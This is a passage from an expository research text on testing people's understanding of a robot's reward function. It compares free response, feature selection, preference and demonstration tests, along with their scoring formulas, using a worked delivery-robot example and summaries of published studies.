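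*Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello, 2025) used GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 to code transcripts from physics education research. With tuned prompts and settings, kappa with the human coding was above 0.6 for three themes and moderate for a fourth. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025), ChatGPT reached only 0.46 on broad categories and 0.41 on finer ones, while a smaller model trained for the task reached 0.75 and 0.63. *Why This and Not That?* (2026) is closer to a free response test, because its material is people's interpretations of an agent's observations. The best of four small open models had a kappa of 0.50 with the human coder, over 199 passages and nine categories.

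Models often agree with each other more than with people. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three models coded 756 short student answers and assigned identical sets of codes to 58.9% of them. Agreement on the more common codes was high, with a median kappa of 0.88, but the study didn't compare the models with human coders, so it can't rule out misreadings shared by all three.

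*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) had five models and three trained people apply 72 codes to teachers' messages to an AI system. The average Jaccard index was 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models, which would normally count against the models. But an education expert who compared pairs of codings without knowing who had produced them preferred the human one 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference well within chance. Only one expert judged the codings, and another might have sided with the human coders more often. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 58.8% of decided cases, but Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 37.3%.

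Models came closest to the human coders on codes with concrete wording, such as grading. The expert strongly preferred human coding for several codes that depended on a teacher's unstated intentions. If the same holds for descriptions of a robot, a model should find "mud" or "puddles" in an answer fairly reliably, but be less reliable at deciding whether "it wants to deliver the package and takes the shortest way" ranks delivery over steps. It would therefore make sense to have a model code the features and people code the rankings.

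Researchers would still need to check the model's coding against human coders on a sample from every group. People who saw a table of weights will tend to write "mud has a higher weight than steps", while people who watched the robot may write "it'll go a bit out of its way to stay clean". A model that recognizes the ranking in the first answer but not in the second would make the table look like the better explanation.

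## Feature selection tests

A feature selection test needs no coders, because people choose their answers from a list. The researcher lists the features in the robot's reward function alongside *decoys*, which are features the robot doesn't use. People select the features they think the robot uses and give each a weight, say from 1 to 10. Someone who knows that the robot avoids mud might not think to write it down in a free response test, but only has to recognise the word in a feature selection test.

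### From weights to a score

Sanneman and Shah score the answers by intersection over union, as they do for free responses. The researcher first replaces the numerical weights with pairwise rankings, so a 10 for delivery and a 5 for steps become "delivery over steps".

The person who wrote, "It wants to deliver the package and takes the shortest way," scored 3/6 = 0.50. Given a list, the same person selects delivery, steps, mud and the decoy "people nearby", and weights them 10, 5, 2 and 1. This answer contains four features and six pairwise rankings, ten items in all. Five are correct: the three real features, delivery over mud, and delivery over steps. The ground truth has six items, so the two sets together contain 10 + 6 − 5 = 11 distinct items, and the score is 5/11 = 0.45. Without the decoy, it would be 5/7 = 0.71.

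The person now recognises mud but scores lower than before. One decoy adds four wrong items because the formula also counts its rankings against the three real features, and a second decoy would add five more. The weight a person gives the decoy doesn't matter, so thinking that people nearby matter more than anything else to the robot lowers the score by the same amount as thinking they barely matter.

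This penalty is hard to defend because the three rankings that the formula marks as wrong are true. A feature that the robot doesn't use has a weight of zero, so delivery, steps and mud do affect its reward more than people nearby do. Adding these rankings to the ground truth would raise the score to 8/11 = 0.73, but a longer list would then give people more credit just for leaving decoys unselected. It is simpler to report the parts separately. This person selected all three real features and one decoy, and got two of the three rankings among the real features right.

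### Choosing the decoys

The 2021 proposal says that the robot should use only some of the features on the list, but not how many decoys to add. Their effect on guessing is easy to work out. Suppose someone selects everything on the delivery robot's list and gives each feature a different weight at random:

| Decoys | Features on the list | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.40 |
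| 3 | 6 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.10 |

The first few decoys make most of the difference, and each one gives people more to consider. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that people reported a higher workload and understood less when the reward function had more features. Those were real features, so the result may not apply to decoys, but it is a reason to keep lists short. Three decoys seem enough for a reward function with three features. Telling people to select exactly three features would give away part of the answer and would barely lower the average score from guessing, which would still be 0.19.

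Decoys also have to be plausible. Almost nobody will select "colour of the parcel", so it does little to separate people who understand the robot from people who don't. Mistakes that people actually make are a better source of decoys. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* used such mistakes to choose wrong routes for learners to correct. It took the most common wrong answer from an earlier study or, if no answer was common enough, one that reflected the most common misconception. For a feature selection test, researchers could first run a small free response test and take the decoys from the features people wrongly name. "People nearby" is a particularly useful decoy, because a co-worker who wrongly believes that the robot avoids people might step in front of it.

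Some plausible decoys are unfair, however. If every step takes the same time, a person who selects "journey time" has described the step penalty in other words. "Progress towards the destination" is also unfair, because a robot rewarded for progress could take all the same routes.

The decoy feature "people nearby" can also be unfair. If the robot never met anyone on the routes participants watched, they have no evidence to rule it out. Participants who read a full table of weights can rule it out immediately, so the decoy would make the table look like a better explanation than the routes. Before using this decoy, the researcher should show the participants who watch routes one where the robot passes close to someone when it could easily have gone around.

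### Ranking a fixed set of features

*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) used a variant without decoys, in which people were given a fixed set of features and asked only to rank them by importance. The *feature ranking* score is the intersection over union of the pairwise rankings alone. The person in the example ranked steps above mud, so two pairwise rankings are in both sets and four are in at least one, which gives a score of 2/4 = 0.50.

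The abbreviation "FR" means free response in the 2021 paper and feature ranking in the 2023 paper, so an FR of 0.50 could come from either test.

Feature ranking can't show whether people know which features count, because the researcher has told them. It also leaves more room for guessing. Ranking three features at random scores 0.40 on average, and someone who assumes that a delivery robot cares most about delivery and guesses the rest averages 0.75. If tied features produce no ranking, a person who puts delivery first and honestly ties mud with steps scores 0.67, less than the 0.75 they would average by guessing.

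Asking people which features are "important" also doesn't test whether they know if a feature raises or lowers the reward. In one of the 2023 surveys, the features were the 25 squares of a grid, each worth between −1 and +1 to the robot. The sample answer ranked the squares worth +1.0 and −1.0 joint first, because the score compares only the sizes of the weights. Someone who thought that the delivery robot earned 3 points for each muddy square, instead of losing 3, would get full marks for feature ranking but would send the robot through the mud.

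In these surveys, a colour-coded map of the rewards stayed on the page while people ranked the squares, so their scores reflect how well they could read the map and how good the map was more than what they remembered.

### Other ways to score the weights

People who compare explanations of machine learning models face a similar scoring problem. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as a disagreement between two methods' feature weights for the same prediction. Twenty-four said the values weren't directly comparable because the methods use different scales. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign.

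Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into scores that can also be used to compare a person's weights with a robot's. The person who scored 0.45 on the 2021 formula has the right top three features (1.00), one of those three in the right position (0.33), and two of the three pairs in the right order (0.67). These scores differ so much that seeing only one could mislead a reader about what this person knows.

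Signs are the easiest part to score. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats zero as a third sign, which suits a list with decoys because the correct answer for each decoy is zero. But most people could guess that a delivery robot is rewarded for deliveries and penalized for mud, so correct signs alone are weak evidence of understanding.

The order of the features adds information but, as in free response tests, leaves out the size of the gaps between them. Any mud penalty between 1 and 20 gives the order delivery, mud, steps. With the fence up, the robot goes through the mud, but if the penalty were 10, the muddy route would score only 4 and the robot would take the ten-step detour. Real learners misjudge these gaps. In one task in the erroneous examples study, a common misconception was that a muddy square was penalized less than two steps.

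Comparing the numbers themselves would catch this, but only after rescaling. Doubling every weight changes nothing about the robot's behaviour, and a person using a scale from 1 to 10 can't enter 20 for delivery anyway. Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe two common measures. *Mean squared error* averages the squared differences between the weights, so it depends on scale. The other measure is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, treated as vectors:

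cosine = (**w**′ · **w**) ÷ (‖**w**′‖ ‖**w**‖)

Here **w** is the true set of weights, **w**′ is the person's, and dividing by their lengths removes the scale. A cosine of 1 means the person's weights are in exactly the right proportions.

The next table applies the measures to four people's weights for delivery, mud and steps. The true weights are 20, −3 and −1. The last column shows how many of the two original maps each person would get right using their weights.

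| Person's weights | Signs right | Feature ranking | Mean squared error | Cosine | Routes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, −6, −2 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 136.7 | 1.00 | 2 of 2 |
| 20, −10, −1 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 16.3 | 0.95 | 1 of 2 |
| 20, 0, −1 | 2 of 3 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 0.99 | 1 of 2 |
| 20, +3, −1 | 2 of 3 | 1.00 | 12.0 | 0.96 | 1 of 2 |

The first person has the proportions exactly right but by far the largest mean squared error. The third thinks mud doesn't affect the robot's reward at all, yet has a cosine of 0.99. The large weight on delivery dominates the cosine, even though delivery has no effect on the choice between routes that all reach the destination.

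Even a good cosine is a weak predictor of behaviour. Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew random sets of weights for three simulated robot tasks and compared each set with the others. The correlation between the cosine and the share of the possible reward that the resulting behaviour earned averaged only 0.41 to 0.45, and ranged from −0.39 to 0.96 in individual cases. They also proved that there is no limit to how much reward an estimate can lose unless its cosine is exactly 1.

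For the delivery robot, the most useful number is probably the ratio of the mud weight to the step weight. The researcher could ask, "How many extra steps is it worth taking to avoid one muddy square?" The right answer is three, and any answer between two and four predicts both original routes. This question is close to asking what the robot will do, so it no longer tests feature understanding alone. Asking such questions also becomes laborious when there are many features.

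However they score the answers, researchers need to tell participants what a weight refers to. On the direct route, the robot loses 6 points for steps and 3 for mud, so a participant who gives steps more weight than mud may be correctly describing which loses the robot more points over the whole trip. Asking about "one more step" and "one more muddy square" removes the ambiguity.

### What the list gives away

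People usually recognise things more easily than they recall them, so this test can detect knowledge that a free response test misses. But selecting mud from a list doesn't show that a person would think of it unprompted, as a supervisor must when deciding whether to send the robot to a swampy yard.

People can also work out answers from the list itself. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested 100 people with a list of goals instead of features. The researchers trained agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man with four different reward functions, which rewarded eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. People saw an explanation of one agent's decisions and chose its goal from the four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

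One explanation showed the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps. With it, people were right 50.5% of the time about the agent that was trying to lose a life, but did little better than guessing on the other three. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. A feature list would have the same problem if only one item could explain a penalty in the examples.

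Another explanation described only the agent's next action, and people who saw it identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time. Comparing that score with chance overstates how much the explanation helped, because people answered "survive" in 144 of 400 cases (36%), although it was the right answer in only 100. Someone who gave that answer equally often without looking at the explanation would identify the surviving agent 36% of the time. Towers and colleagues suspect that people found it easier to believe that an agent was trying to survive or eat dots than to lose lives.

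The score of people who take the test without seeing the robot or any explanation is therefore a better baseline than random guessing. Most of them will select delivery, so selecting it is weak evidence of understanding. The erroneous examples study reduced such guessing by disguising the features, showing mud as yellow squares and recharging stations as green hexagons. Disguises work well in an on-screen game, but they don't suit a test for supervisors, who need to know how the robot treats real mud.

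Some people also select more items than others when they are unsure. Reporting the share of real features and the share of decoys each person selected shows this, since someone who selects everything will have 100% for both.

### When people think in other features

A researcher who gives people a list of features assumes that they divide up the situation the same way. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) explains that features are hard to design, even for robots that learn what people want, because they have to be representative, expressive and in the right mathematical form. The same difficulties apply to a test. One person may think the robot "stays clean", which covers mud but also puddles and dust. Another may think it tolerates one muddy square but never two in a row, which no single mud weight can express. Both might select mud, and the weights they gave it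 would not show the difference. Adding a "something else" box would help, although someone would have to code the answers.

People may also weight a feature wrongly because they misunderstood the scene. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) describes a machine that infers a person's values from the path they take to one of two goals. If the person preferred the other goal but didn't notice the notches that make it reachable, the machine would wrongly conclude that they prefer the goal they chose.

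People watching a robot can make the same mistake. Someone who doesn't notice the fence on the delivery robot's map will think the robot went through the mud when it could have taken a dry route of eight steps, and would reasonably infer a mud penalty below 2. Their reasoning about the reward is sound, but the test records only that their weight is too low, so it helps to ask what they thought the robot could have done instead.

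## Preference tests

In a preference test, the researcher generates a few trajectories, shows them side by side, and asks a person which one the robot's reward function rates highest, then repeats this with other sets. Sanneman and Shah score the share of these questions, or *queries*, that the person answers correctly. The person doesn't have to plan a route or put anything into words. Someone who misses the fence on the delivery robot's map doesn't know which routes were open, and showing the available routes removes most of that problem.

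### Two queries about mud

| Routes shown | Robot's rewards | Correct answer | Who gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps with mud, or 8 dry steps | 11 and 12 | Dry | People who think a muddy square costs less than two steps |
| 6 steps with mud, or 10 dry steps | 11 and 10 | Muddy | People who think it costs more than four steps, or that the robot always avoids mud |

A person can answer either query correctly while misunderstanding the reward function. Someone who thinks the robot always stays dry gets the first one right, and someone who thinks it always takes the shortest route gets the second one right. Anyone who gets both right without guessing must think the mud weight is between 2 and 4.

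Adding muddy squares narrows the range of weights consistent with a person's answers. If the robot must choose between three muddy squares and eight extra dry steps, it stays dry, because it would lose 9 points in the mud and 8 on the steps. A person who believes the weight is 2.5 would calculate a loss of 7.5 points in the mud and wrongly predict the muddy route. If the dry route takes ten extra steps instead, the robot goes through the mud. A person who predicts both choices correctly is using a weight between 2.67 and 3.33.

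These queries don't test the delivery weight. To test it, the researcher could ask whether the robot would rather stay at home than walk 22 dry steps to deliver a parcel. It would, since the trip scores −2.

### Whose preference?

In a preference test, people have to report what the robot's reward function favours. The name can be misleading, because people usually answer preference queries by saying what they want themselves. Sanneman and Shah describe asking people to select the best trajectory, and a participant could easily take "best" to mean best in their own opinion.

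The yard manager who wants a mud penalty of 10 would then choose the ten-step detour in the second query, despite knowing that the robot would take the muddy route. The researcher would mistake this disagreement for a misunderstanding. A clearer question is, "Which route scores highest under the robot's own rules, even if you would choose differently?"

Even when a question is clearly worded, people who are unsure of the answer can still fall back on their own preferences. If those match the robot's, they score well without having learned anything about it. One check is to ask a separate group, who have never seen the robot, which routes they would choose, and to include queries where their usual answer differs from the robot's. Another is to ask each participant which route they would choose and which the robot would choose. A correct answer about the robot is better evidence of understanding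 when it differs from the person's own choice.

### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a person answers 6 of 8 two-route queries correctly. The raw score is 0.75, but guessing would earn 0.50 on average. The usual correction is:

corrected score = (share correct − chance level) ÷ (1 − chance level)

The corrected score is (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.50. Guessing gives a corrected score of 0 on average, and a negative score is worse than guessing.

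Eight queries provide little evidence about one person's understanding. Of the 256 equally likely patterns of guesses, 28 have six correct answers, 8 have seven and 1 has eight, so someone who guesses has a 37/256, or 14%, chance of getting at least six right. With 16 queries, the same score of 0.75 requires 12 correct answers, and the chance of guessing at least that many is 4%.

Offering four routes per query instead of two helps more. It lowers the chance level to 0.25 and the probability of getting at least 6 of 8 right by guessing to 0.4%. But the extra routes have to be plausible, because if people can dismiss two of them at a glance, the chance level is still one half.

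The correction also assumes that people who don't know the answer choose at random, but many will follow a rule instead. If the dry route is correct in six of the eight queries, a person who thinks the robot always avoids mud gets 0.75, or 0.50 after correction. With four dry answers and four muddy ones, the same person gets a corrected score of 0. That score is fairer, but it hides that the person has a definite belief rather than guessing. The mistakes reveal the belief, since all four are on queries where the robot goes through mud.

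### Choosing queries by information gain

Sanneman and Shah choose their queries by *information gain*, using a method that Bıyık, Palan and colleagues developed in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) for robots learning what a user wants. The robot keeps a probability for each candidate set of weights, shows the user two trajectories, and updates the probabilities after each answer.

An earlier method, volume removal, chose the query whose answer was expected to eliminate the most candidate reward functions. A robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second, might ask its user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which few people could tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues proved that the method would even give its highest score to a query that shows the same trajectory twice.

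Their alternative takes the user's difficulty into account:

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the weights)

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The first term is how unsure the robot is about the user's answer. The second is how unsure a user with known weights would be, averaged over the candidates. A good query has an answer that is hard for the robot to predict but easy for the user to give.

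The same calculation works for a person's beliefs about the delivery robot. Suppose the person is equally likely to think the mud weight is 1, 3, 5 or 7. In the model of choice that Bıyık and colleagues use, people pick the better of two routes 73% of the time when its reward is one point higher, and 95% of the time when it is three points higher. A query comparing one muddy square with four extra steps then gains 0.44 bits, and one comparing two muddy squares with eight extra steps gains 0.72 bits. Both queries separate beliefs of 1 and 3 from beliefs of 5 and 7, but the second doubles the gaps in reward, so people less often choose the route they believe is worse.

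In a user study, 15 people answered queries about two simulated tasks and 12 answered queries about a real robot arm's movements. Each person got 15 queries from each method in random order and rated how easy each one was. They found the information gain queries easier in all three settings.

A method for teaching robots is only partly suited to testing people. As in teaching, a good test query is one that people with different beliefs answer differently and that each of them can answer with confidence. But when the method is used to teach a robot, there is no known correct weight to compare answers with, so distinguishing a belief that the weight is 5 from a belief that it is 7 is as useful as distinguishing 1 from 3. A researcher who already knows that the weight is 3 cares much more about distinguishing 1 from 3.

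Bıyık and colleagues' robot chooses each query based on the previous answers, which makes learning efficient. In a test, this would cause a bigger problem, because participants would get different queries of different difficulty and their shares of correct answers would no longer be comparable. Sanneman and Shah don't say whether their queries would adapt. It would be safer to run a pilot study to find out what people tend to believe, use information gain to choose one set of queries that distinguishes those beliefs from the true reward function, and give everyone that set.

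### How few queries are enough

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) worked out how short such a test can be when a human tests a robot. In one example, a robot on an island should gain 50 points for reaching a green square, lose 1 for each white square, and lose 50 for each square of water. Two preference queries are enough to verify any robot's values there. One checks that the robot would rather reach the green square than cross more white squares, and the other checks that it prefers white squares to water.

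This works because each answer rules out every set of weights that would have produced the opposite answer. The test is complete once all the remaining weights lead to behaviour that is optimal under the human's reward function. The two queries about mud are enough to complete the test for the two original maps, but not for a map with three muddy squares.

The proof assumes a robot that always answers according to one linear reward function, with features it shares with the tester. People don't meet these assumptions, because they guess, miscount squares and believe in features that don't exist. Someone guessing would pass a two-query test 25% of the time. Requiring five correct answers out of five reduces that to 3%, but a person who knows the reward function and answers one query in twenty wrong by mistake would then fail 23% of the time.

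Brown and colleagues also built tests for a simulated driving task from preferences, without starting from a reward function. With preferences from a simulated person, one six-query test classified every robot correctly. In a pilot, a test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate. Noise in people's choices probably explains at least some of the drop, and the same noise would affect people's answers if they were the ones being tested.

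### A preference test with a self-driving car

Huang and colleagues used preference queries to find out which examples of driving best teach people a simulated car's reward function. They ruled out asking people to write down the function's weights. They also ruled out having people drive as the car would, because "people can drive like themselves, but not so easily like others."

Participants first watched the car drive in one or more situations. Different groups saw examples chosen by different methods. Participants then saw six new situations, two each for merging, braking and being tailgated. In each, they chose which of four trajectories best matched the car's driving style and rated from 1 to 7 how closely each matched. The three wrong trajectories scored well below the right one under the car's reward function, so that the options didn't look too similar. Of 191 people in the main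 experiment, 161 passed an attention check.

One method chose examples for a perfect reasoner, who would need to see only one example. Another method, which assumed that people can't distinguish trajectories that look alike, led to significantly better scores than the first (p = 0.025). But its scores weren't significantly better than those from a typical random selection of eight examples (p = 0.23).

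The number of examples made almost no difference (r = 0.03), but it mattered whether people had seen each of the car's strategies. Those who had seen only one of the two strategies for a type of situation did worse on queries about the other than people who had seen neither. For example, people who had only seen the car merge in front of another car seem to have concluded that it always does. The test could detect this mistake because it included a situation for each strategy. When Huang and colleagues made sure that the better method's examples covered every strategy, the method did beat random selection, though only just (p = 0.049, without correcting for the number of comparisons).

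The scoring does not separate knowledge from confidence. A correct choice added the person's confidence rating to the score, and a wrong one subtracted it. With four options, a person who guesses and always reports a confidence of 1 averages −0.5, while one who guesses and always reports 7 averages −3.5, though neither knows anything about the car. Reporting the share of correct choices as well would separate the two. So would reporting the share of people who chose the right strategy, since two of the four options followed each strategy and someone who knew only the strategy would choose correctly half the time.

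Huang and colleagues' methods for choosing examples also assume that people already know the features, which included distance from the other car, acceleration and turning, and need to learn only the weights. The test can't check this assumption. A participant who thinks the car merges in front because it hates following other cars may pick the right trajectory for a reason unrelated to its reward function. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may use a richer set of features than the car does, or may just learn patterns of behaviour.

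### From reward to preference

Even a person who knows every weight has to turn that knowledge into a choice, and there is more than one reasonable way to do it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared two of them for short pieces of behaviour, or *segments*. A segment's *partial return* is the sum of the rewards within it. Its regret also takes into account where it leaves the robot:

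regret = best reward possible from the start − (reward so far + best reward possible from the end)

Partial return and regret can favour different segments. Suppose a preference test shows only the first three steps of two routes on the open map. In one, the robot walks three steps towards the destination and crosses the muddy square, losing 6 points. In the other, it walks three dry steps the wrong way, losing 3, and will have to walk back. Partial return, the sum of the rewards in a segment, favours the second. Regret favours the first, because the best total still possible falls from 12 at the start to 11 after the first segment and to 6 after the second, giving regrets of 1 and 6. Most people would surely pick the first segment, and a researcher scoring answers by partial return would mark them wrong.

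Knox and colleagues taught people a reward function, expressed in dollars, for a delivery van on a grid, and collected 1,812 choices from 50 people who passed a comprehension check. Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but both rules left a lot unexplained. The average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss.

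People can also switch between the rules. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues kept the van's reward function fixed and changed how they asked for preferences. In one experiment, they showed people each segment's partial return or regret. In another, they trained people to choose by one of these measures. In a third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". The table shows how often people's choices matched each rule.

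| What changed | Rule | Control group | Group steered towards the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values on display | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Values on display | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Wording of the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Wording of the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The control group in the training experiment best shows how much the scoring rule matters. The same answers were 53.7% correct by one rule and 68.8% correct by the other. If this had been a test of understanding, the choice of rule would have changed the result by 15 percentage points.

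The groups in the training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people each, all of whom had understood the task. In the wording experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded the data of the 33 people, out of 60, who had failed a comprehension test or chosen to run into a sheep, the worst outcome in the game. Better knowledge of the reward function is unlikely to explain the shifts, because it should have improved the match with both rules, and no group had the best match with both.

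A preference test can avoid most of this problem by showing complete routes from the same starting point. Knox and colleagues point out that the two rules then agree if actions have predictable effects. When chance affects the results, the rules can still differ, because a winning lottery ticket has a good outcome even if buying it was a bad decision. The instructions should therefore say whether to judge the outcome or the decision. Any practice round with feedback should use a different robot, or it may teach people the answers.

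### Scoring a whole ranking

Asking only for the best of three routes leaves out what the person thinks of the other two. A full ranking includes it, and the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* turns the ranking into a score. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) to measure how well a reward function matches a human's preferences. It takes every pair of trajectories that the human has compared and applies a standard measure of agreement between rankings, Kendall's tau-b:

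coefficient = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the human and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y is the number that only the human ties. The coefficient ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect match.

To test a person instead of a reward function, a researcher can use the same formula and treat the robot's ranking as the ground truth. The delivery robot ranks the eight-step route first, the muddy six-step route second and the ten-step route last:

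| Person's ranking | P | Q | Y | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps, 6 muddy steps, 10 steps | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 8 steps, 10 steps, 6 muddy steps | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 6 muddy steps, 8 steps, 10 steps | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 8 steps, then the other two tied | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |

The second person thinks the robot always avoids mud, and the third thinks it ignores mud. If they only had to pick the best route, the second would be right and the third wrong. But as measured by the coefficient, their rankings are equally far from the robot's.

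If nobody reports a tie, the coefficient for a set of two-route queries equals the chance-corrected score. For example, six right answers and two wrong ones give (6 − 2)/8 = 0.50.

Unlike in the feature ranking test, people can raise their expected score by admitting uncertainty with a tie. The fourth person in the table would average only 0.67 by guessing the order of the last two routes. But the benefit of ties may be too large. A person who gets four of eight queries right and calls the other four "about equal" scores 0.71, more than someone with six right and two wrong. Someone who ties everything has no score, because the formula divides by zero. Researchers who allow ties should report how many each person used.

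Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential shaping never changes the coefficient when all trajectories start from the same place. This is useful for comparing reward functions, but it means a person who wrongly believes the robot earns points for progress can still score 1.00.

So far, the coefficient has been a tool for people who design reward functions. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners adjusted eight weights for a simulated lunar lander until they matched an expert's preferences. Everyone could see the total reward for each trajectory, and six also saw the coefficient. Landers trained with the weights from those six touched down on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The result suggests that people find the coefficient helpful as feedback, but it doesn't show how well the coefficient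 measures understanding.

The coefficient's main weakness for that purpose is that it counts every pair of routes equally. Swapping two routes that are next to each other in the ranking lowers it by the same amount whether they are worth 12 and 11 points or 12 and −50, although only the second mistake would matter much to someone working beside the robot.

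## Demonstration tests

A demonstration test is harder than a preference test because the person has to come up with the route. The researcher shows them a new map and asks for the route that earns the most under the robot's reward function. They draw the route or steer a marker along it with the keyboard, and the researcher scores it by its regret. A co-worker does something similar when predicting where the robot will go next.

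*Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) reports four online studies that used this test, with nearly 800 people in total. In the first study, participants practised the controls on a game with a live reward counter and a reward function made up for practice. Then, for each of three games, they watched an agent move around a small grid and predicted its route on six new maps. All three games showed coloured shapes instead of mud or parcels.

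### From regret to a score

On the open map, the delivery robot's best route earns 12 points and the muddy route earns 11, so a person who draws the muddy route has a regret of 1. Sanneman and Shah convert regret into a score:

score = 1 − (best reward − person's reward) ÷ best reward

The muddy route scores 1 − 1/12 = 0.92. The 1/12 is subtracted from 1 so that the score can be added to those from the other three tests, where higher is better and 1 is perfect.

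In 2023, Sanneman and colleagues divided by a different number:

score = 1 − (best reward − person's reward) ÷ (best reward − worst reward)

A trip has a worst possible reward only if it has to end at some point. Suppose the delivery robot must keep moving until it delivers the parcel or has taken 15 steps, and the only muddy square is two steps from the start. The worst it can do is enter the mud seven times and never deliver, which earns −15 − 21 = −36. The muddy route then scores 1 − 1/48 = 0.98.

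Both scores look excellent, yet the person may believe that the robot doesn't mind mud at all, and mud is the main thing this map can test. The error looks small partly because everyone who reaches the destination collects 20 points for the delivery. Changing the delivery weight changes the scores, although the person makes exactly the same mistake:

| Delivery weight | Best route | Muddy route | 2021 score | 2023 score |
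|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 | 91 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 12 | 11 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0 | −1 | undefined | 0.97 |
| 5 | −3 | −4 | 1.33 | 0.97 |

The 2021 formula fails when the best reward is zero or negative. With a delivery weight of 5, it gives the muddy route 1 − 1/(−3) = 1.33, above the supposed maximum of 1. The ten-step detour is worse but scores even higher, at 1.67. Negative best rewards could easily occur in a real study. One of Lee's games also involves a delivery, but its reward function has only penalties for steps and mud and a bonus for recharging, so every route without a recharge has a negative reward.

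The 2023 formula always gives a score between 0 and 1, but the score depends on the lowest reward the robot could get. If the robot is allowed 30 steps instead of 15, that lowest reward falls to −75 and the muddy route's score rises from 0.98 to 0.99, even though the person understands no more.

As in a feature selection test, people who have never seen the robot provide a more informative baseline. If they take the shortest route, their average regret on the open map is 1. Dividing by that average instead gives the muddy route a score of 0, which is fair because a person who chooses it has shown no knowledge that people who have never seen the robot lack. Someone misled by a bad explanation could score below 0.

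### The case for raw regret

Lee decided against normalising regret by dividing it by the size of the best reward. On two example maps, a person makes the same mistake of going through mud that the robot would avoid. The regret is 0.64 on both maps, but the normalised regret is 0.60 on one and 0.43 on the other, where the trip is longer.

These numbers follow from the weights in Lee's game, which are −3 for mud, 3.5 for recharging and −1 for each step, all divided by 4.72 so that their squares add up to 1. A regret of 0.64 is therefore the penalty for one muddy square, and the best routes on the two maps have total penalties of about five steps and seven steps. Dividing the mud penalty by these totals gives 3/5 = 0.60 and 3/7 = 0.43. Lee wanted to measure how much people had learned, and someone who misjudges the mud is equally wrong about it on a long trip and a short one.

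Normalising regret makes more sense for judging how much a mistake matters. In Lee's example, a ten-minute detour is negligible on a five-hour journey to a conference but doubles a ten-minute commute from the hotel. A supervisor who wants to know what share of the robot's efficiency would be lost to a bad prediction should use normalised regret, as long as the best reward isn't close to zero.

Raw regret is a poor way to compare different games, though, because the same regret can equal a different number of steps in each. In Lee's third study, average regret was 0.18 in the delivery game and 0.45 in a game where the agent could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for moving. After scaling, the penalty for a step is 0.21 in the delivery game and 0.72 in the skateboard game, so people lost the equivalent of about 0.85 steps per map in the first and 0.62 in the second. Participants rated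 the skateboard game as harder, and it may be, but the regrets don't establish that.

Raw regret is the best choice for comparing people or explanations on the same maps, and converting it into steps makes it easier to read. The 2023 formula is more useful for combining maps with very different stakes, or for adding the result to other scores out of 1. Researchers who use the formula should report the worst reward and the limit on trip length.

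Researchers can also count how many people find the best route. This avoids every problem of scale but treats a nearly optimal route the same as a terrible one. In the third study, Lee first used this count and found no significant differences between teaching methods, then switched to regret and found one. Regret is probably the more sensitive measure, but researchers should choose between the two before they see the data.

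Regret doesn't show which way a person is mistaken, either. Someone who draws the muddy route on the open map thinks the penalty for mud is less than that for two steps, and someone who draws the ten-step route with the fence up thinks it is more than that for four, but both have a regret of 1. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, find the direction of the mistake by working out which weights would make each wrong route at least as good as the right one. They treat other weights as less likely, not impossible, to allow for later answers that contradict earlier ones.

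### How hard is the map?

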